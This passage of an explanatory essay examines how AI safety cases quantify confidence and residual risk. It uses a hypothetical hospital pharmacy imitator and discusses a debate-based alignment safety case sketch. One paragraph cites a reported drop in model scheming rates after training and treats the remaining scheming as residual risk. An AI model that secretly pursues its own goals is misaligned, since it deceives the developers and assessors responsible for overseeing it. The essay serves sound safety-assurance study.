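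Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a later template about cyberattacks. They chose the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven components, each with its own confidence. Multiplying made-up confidences of 60% to 90% gives about 17% for the whole claim, while adding the corresponding doubts leaves no confidence. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each component. The hospital's limit is much stricter and would require about 99.9986% confidence in each of seven components with equal doubts.

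Barrett and colleagues also noticed that a thorough case tends to score worse than a careless one, because each stated claim adds some doubt. An assessor who looked only at the total would reward the designer for leaving claims out. The total for the pharmacy case would rise by 0.001 if its author admitted a doubt of one in 1,000 about the software, although the imitator would be no more dangerous.

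*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses an average error rate. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer trains the agent by having two AI systems debate each answer in front of a human judge, a setup that should reward honesty. If several unsolved problems have solutions, the agent will give wrong answers in at most a fraction ε of cases. This error rate is averaged over the outputs of one system, not over possible demonstrators, so it is at least about the system the company will use.

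However, the average doesn't limit the harm from any single error. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and then argue that a disaster would require at least Z of them. If ε is 10⁻⁶ and the agent takes 10,000 actions, the expected number of errors is 0.01. A disaster that requires five errors then has a probability of at most 0.01/5, or 0.2%, however the errors cluster, and below one in a trillion if they are independent. In the pharmacy, one wrong approval can kill, so Z is 1 and the bound is 1%.

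Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. The argument also relies on retraining the agent during deployment to keep its error rate down, which in high-stakes settings is too late if the first error is fatal. They state most of their claims as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but in a real case they would prefer probabilities, such as separate distributions over ε and Z.

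When a case needs an explicit number, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability inside the claim and supporting it with evidence. The hospital can do this for the risk of losing the truth and the risk from queries, since both describe how often something happens, but not for the claim that her rule is in the class, which is either true or false. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a case might combine the two approaches by putting chance events inside the claims and assessing uncertainty about the world from outside, as the pharmacy's total already does.

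Assurance 2.0 also requires somebody to assess and accept each doubt that remains at the end, and the case must show that the doubt poses negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want the case to be so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Learning that the pharmacist's rule is missing from the class would change it. An assessor who follows this method can't accept the 1% as a remaining doubt, because it is a hundred times the whole limit.

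Barrett and colleagues point out that assessing a doubt under this rule requires estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, which nobody can do convincingly for a hazard nobody has thought of. They suggest a category for doubts about the surroundings in which a system will work. An example would be the possibility that a new drug comes on the market after the designer has fixed the hypothesis class.

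Safety engineers disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too optimistic. Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that every one could give implausible results. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single number can express confidence in a case. The pharmacy's total is most useful for showing which claim needs work and is much less reliable as a measurement of the risk.

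In their 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues find that nearly all the analysis in AI safety cases is qualitative, and they expect many of the numerical methods from older industries to struggle with AI. As an example of how a rate can enter the argument, they cite a report by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They say the developer may then accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the rate is an average over tests, so an assessor would still need to know whether the remaining cases are the most harmful ones.

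Feakins and colleagues also discuss who accepts a residual risk. In established industries this is the risk owner, the person or organisation responsible for the system. In the pharmacy that would be the hospital, and the assessor must make sure the hospital knows what it is accepting. British regulation also requires the owner to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Asking the pharmacist about daily methotrexate takes a minute, so the hospital would have to do it even if the total were already within the limit.

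### What the assessor can do

The assessor can ask the hospital to narrow how it uses the imitator. Suppose the imitator handles only the kinds of order for which a wrong approval rarely does lasting harm, and the pharmacist decides the rest as she does now. Suppose also that if claim 1 or claim 2 fails, the imitator makes ten wrong approvals in the year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of irreversible harm. Those two claims then contribute 0.011 × 0.001, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, to the total instead of 0.011. With 50 queries at 10⁻⁶ each and 10⁻⁵ for claim 4, the total is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the limit. The hospital has in effect created the low-stakes setting that the debate sketch requires. The case now depends on the list of permitted orders, but other pharmacists can check that list line by line, which they can't do with a prior.

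Limiting how long the system is used helps less. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a new aircraft type at first needs assurance for only a few months and a few planes, after which its record can support a longer claim. If ten orders for daily methotrexate arrive each year at random, a one-month trial has about a 57% chance of including one. The shorter trial would avoid less than half of the danger from such orders, and the hospital would learn very little from a month without an accident.

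The hospital could also add queries for rare decisions, whatever the hypotheses predict, by forbidding the imitator to approve any kind of order until the pharmacist has decided an example of it. If the examples are invented orders that she decides during quiet hours, no patient has to wait. A thousand of them at a minute each would take about 17 hours. Suppose this safeguard has a 0.5% chance of missing a dangerous order, perhaps because she decides differently on a busy ward. A fatal approval then requires two failures, and if they are independent, the chance of both is 0.011 × 0.005, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. If better cover at night also reduces the risk per query to 10⁻⁷, 300 live queries add 3 × 10⁻⁵. With 10⁻⁵ for claim 4, the total is 9.5 × 10⁻⁵.

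That is barely within the limit, and it assumes the two failures are independent. If the designer wrote both the hypothesis class and the invented orders, the same oversight could spoil both, and the chance of a double failure could be as high as 0.5%, fifty times the limit. Someone other than the designer should therefore write the orders, preferably someone who knows which mistakes have killed patients elsewhere.

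If neither change is practical, the assessor should reject the case. Rejection means only that nobody has shown the imitator to be safe enough, not that it is dangerous. The hospital still has its pharmacist. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to review a case, not rebuild it, but the assessor can tell the designer where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts that have the largest effect on the total and take the least effort to settle. For this imitator, that means asking the pharmacist more questions before trying to improve the theorem.
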